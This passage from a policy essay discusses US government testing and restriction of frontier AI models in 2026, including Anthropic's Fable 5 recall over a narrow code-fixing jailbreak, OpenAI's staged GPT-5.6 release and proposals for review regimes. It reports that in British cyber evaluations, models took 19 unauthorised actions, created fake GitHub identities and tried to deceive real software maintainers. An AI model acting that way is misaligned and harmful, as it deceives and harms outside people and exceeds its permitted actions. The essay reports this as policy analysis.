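The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order is slightly ambiguous about the director's role. Several agencies develop the benchmark, and the director then makes "such a determination", which could refer to the threshold, the individual model or both. The objection holds under any of these readings, because the NSA helps write the test and makes the final decision on the result.

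The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of its federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Federal officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP. The extra step would take time, but the Federation considers the delay manageable because the centres already work for the department.

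This would be better than letting a developer choose its own assessor. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors these centres, so the centres would be more independent of the companies than of the officials whose benchmark they were checking. They would probably catch technical errors but would be less likely to resist a political decision about a particular company.

The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. This would be easier to do and could matter a lot commercially, because a security company that gets a powerful model weeks before its rivals has a large advantage.

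### The recall of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic had its Fable 5 model tested in the weeks before its release. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to get round the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests.

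On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

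The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic learned verbally that officials were worried about a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. By Anthropic's account, the technique had found only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check the company's account.

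Axios reported that Amazon had alerted the government to the jailbreak. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, adds that the officials Amazon told had not been involved in the earlier safety tests. Anthropic had therefore cooperated with one part of the government before launch, and another part shut the models down afterwards. There was also no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify action. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that such a scale might have prevented the export controls.

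The administration later lifted the restrictions. Sexton complains that it never explained why or said what had made the models safe to restore.

In its statement, Anthropic didn't dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models. It asked for a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law, and warned that if officials applied the same standard to every company, almost nobody could release a new frontier model. That warning seems justified. If, as Anthropic suspects, no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, a rule that allows a recall over one narrow jailbreak could apply to any of them.

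### OpenAI's two-week wait

OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to the government about a month before the planned launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, held meetings with the White House in early June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company knew it might have to release the model in stages but had not expected officials to approve customers one by one.

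On 24 June Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two days later OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) traced the request for a limited release to concerns at two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology. It was unclear how officials decided which companies qualified.

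CAISI then did further testing while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI a "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026), and OpenAI scheduled the public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the limited release and about six weeks after the government first saw the model. This is the clearest case of government testing delaying a frontier release. But Axios did not report any finding that explained the delay or any change to the model that ended it, so it isn't clear what the public gained from waiting.

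| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government involvement before launch | Testing of Fable's safeguards | About a month of previews |
| Form of the restriction | Written export-control order | Request to the company |
| What prompted it | A jailbreak reported by Amazon | Concerns at two White House offices |
| Who kept access | Nobody | About 20 approved companies |
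| Published criteria | None | None |
| Date for a decision | None | None |
| How it ended | Government lifted the order | "Green light" after CAISI tests |

### Whether this was approval in practice

The White House denies that it approved GPT-5.6. An official told Axios that no permission was "required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI also described its limited launch as voluntary, whereas Anthropic had received an order.

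This is probably right legally, since no statute required OpenAI to wait. But two weeks earlier the government had taken a competitor's best models off the market in a single evening, and any sensible developer would treat the next request almost as an order. OpenAI released the model to customers only as officials agreed to it, which is how approval regulation works.

This approval also had no real deadline. The government had already had GPT-5.6 for about 30 days when the restrictions began, and OpenAI could say only that it hoped for a broad release in the "coming weeks". Nothing in the executive order would have stopped officials from taking another month.

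The wait was short, which is some evidence that an informal review can move quickly. But officials were dealing with one urgent case, and a wealthy company had sent its experts to help. Giving ten models the same attention would have been much harder.

The denial also leaves the developer with no decision to challenge in court. A Chinese company that keeps revising its chatbot is in the same position, whereas Anthropic had a written order to dispute.

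Sexton suspects unequal treatment. GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5 but faced no such order, and Anthropic had previously fallen out with the Defense Department. Axios saw the restrictions on GPT-5.6 as a sign that the government was no longer singling Anthropic out. But OpenAI negotiated a delay before its public launch, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw models customers were already using. Politics, timing or a real difference in risk could explain this, but outsiders can't tell which because the government hasn't published its reasons.

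Altman called the process "very productive" on CNBC. But OpenAI had earlier written in a blog post that this kind of government control over access shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those defending computer networks.

### The August rules that nobody published

On 4 August, three days after the executive order's deadline, the White House presented its testing framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The companies agreed to it, but the administration decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people familiar with the meeting and from press reports, which *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) brings together.

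The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but a source told Nolan that neither term is clearly defined. Companies submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies have up to 30 days to review it. Officials learn more about what customers will get by testing a nearly finished model, but the developer has less time to fix any problems they find.

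During the review, the company keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs who uses it and limits its own employees' access. This could be the most useful part of the framework because it restricts internal use, which most release-based rules don't cover. However, the restrictions start only once the company has submitted the model.

The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic had jointly asked the administration to cover all highly capable models, open or closed, according to Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*. The two companies had a commercial reason to want this, but also a good argument, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Some open-weight developers also dislike the exemption because they fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

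Critics with quite different politics objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted a civilian agency to do the work where the public could question it. On 9 September, a coalition letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked Trump to release the framework. The test questions may need to be secret, but that doesn't explain why the definition of a covered model has to be secret too.

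### Britain's testers

Britain's AI Security Institute does much the same job as CAISI and also depends on developers for access, but it has been more open about some of its results. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) reports that before OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, the institute found a universal jailbreak and published the finding. Publishing such results puts some pressure on a developer even when the testers can't block a release.

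The institute has trouble keeping staff too. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp has worked with the British government on AI evaluation, told Axios that several times officials had left for jobs at OpenAI with two weeks' notice or less. He recommends starting with a specific threat, such as a biological weapon, and measuring how much a model adds to it. American officials could have used this method to judge whether Fable's jailbreak helped attackers do anything they couldn't already do.

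Government testing can be dangerous. During the institute's cyber evaluations in July, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version of GPT-5.6, took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub and tried to deceive people who maintain real software. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards. Nolan reports that the institute is now adding network controls and live monitoring. A mandatory testing law would lead to many more such tests, so it should include security rules for testers as well as developers.

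### The Joint Commitment

The September accord relies on the companies rather than on government testers. Its formal title is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump signed it alongside leaders of the six companies. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text, which asks each company for four layers of control:

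1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls are working.
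4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The commitment applies during training, so it covers dangers that a test shortly before launch would miss. But none of the four layers includes a capability threshold, a pass mark or a government test. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do, so a developer could get a good report for weak controls that worked as designed. Each company also finds its own auditor, the arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat.

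Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitment. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it was only a start. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

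In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the commitment "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. This is fair if the alternative is no outside audit. But the commitment does not address the summer's main problem, which is that officials can still use export controls without published criteria, even against a company that has all four layers in place.

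### Mandatory review or an independent standard

Sexton argues that Congress should make review mandatory and that a model that fails should stay off the market. Cars, medicines and nuclear technology already face checks before they reach the public, and nobody would let a drug company opt out of them whenever it liked. To the usual objection that this would give the government a veto over AI, Sexton replies that the White House already has one, as Anthropic discovered, and that a law would make it more predictable.

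Under Sexton's plan, a law would define frontier models by both training and capability, and organisations that defend critical infrastructure would get access first. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit and be reversible where possible. Reviewers would publish as much of their reasoning as they could and consult intelligence agencies about classified threats. Sexton doesn't say how long a review should last or what should happen if it isn't finished in time, which are two of the most important choices in designing a testing law.

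Sexton is also undecided about who should do the reviewing. CAISI would have clear authority and easier access to classified information, but a president could interfere with it. Licensed verification organisations would be more independent of the White House, but AI companies would pay them, and they might approve models without proper scrutiny. Either way, Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, more than six times its current budget. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has asked for the same amount, so the funding may be easier to agree on than the reviewer's powers.

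Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the president would end up controlling any new regulator. He says that after the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. He applies this to several current proposals, including an office that could block releases and a FINRA-style body reporting to a Treasury official. In each case, the president could fire the person in charge.

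Gadinis would instead build on what companies already do. Microsoft's internal reviewers of sensitive uses have handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. The large developers publish safety frameworks and have outsiders test some models before release. Gadinis thinks they still need a written standard that applies to all of them and independent auditors to check that they follow it.

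The model for this is accounting. In 1973 the profession set up an international committee to write accounting standards, which the industry largely controlled for decades. The US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise the committee's rules until that control ended. In 2001 the body became independent of the companies that funded it, with full-time members who gave up their other jobs. Since 2009, a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but not its rules. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

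This is a good design for writing a standard, and it would protect the tests from both the president and the companies. But it depends heavily on government. Industry gave up control of the board because a regulator demanded it, and companies follow accounting standards because the law requires them to. Independent standards and private auditors didn't prevent the Enron fraud. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a new board to inspect auditors and put it under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Reforming the international board took 28 years, which is far too slow for AI.

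Gadinis is probably right that Congress can't create an AI agency that is fully independent of the president, but the power to fire officials doesn't let a president ignore a statute. If the law lists the grounds for blocking a model and requires written reasons, a president can replace an official who refuses to act against a disfavoured company, but the replacement still has to convince a judge that those grounds apply. Presidential control would be much more dangerous if the regulator's powers were vague.

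The two proposals could work together, with an independent board writing the standard and CAISI testing models against it. Such a standard might have given officials a way to judge how serious Fable's jailbreak was before they acted in June. But it wouldn't have stopped them from using export controls, because those powers come from a different law. To prevent that, Congress would also have to limit the use of export controls against AI models.
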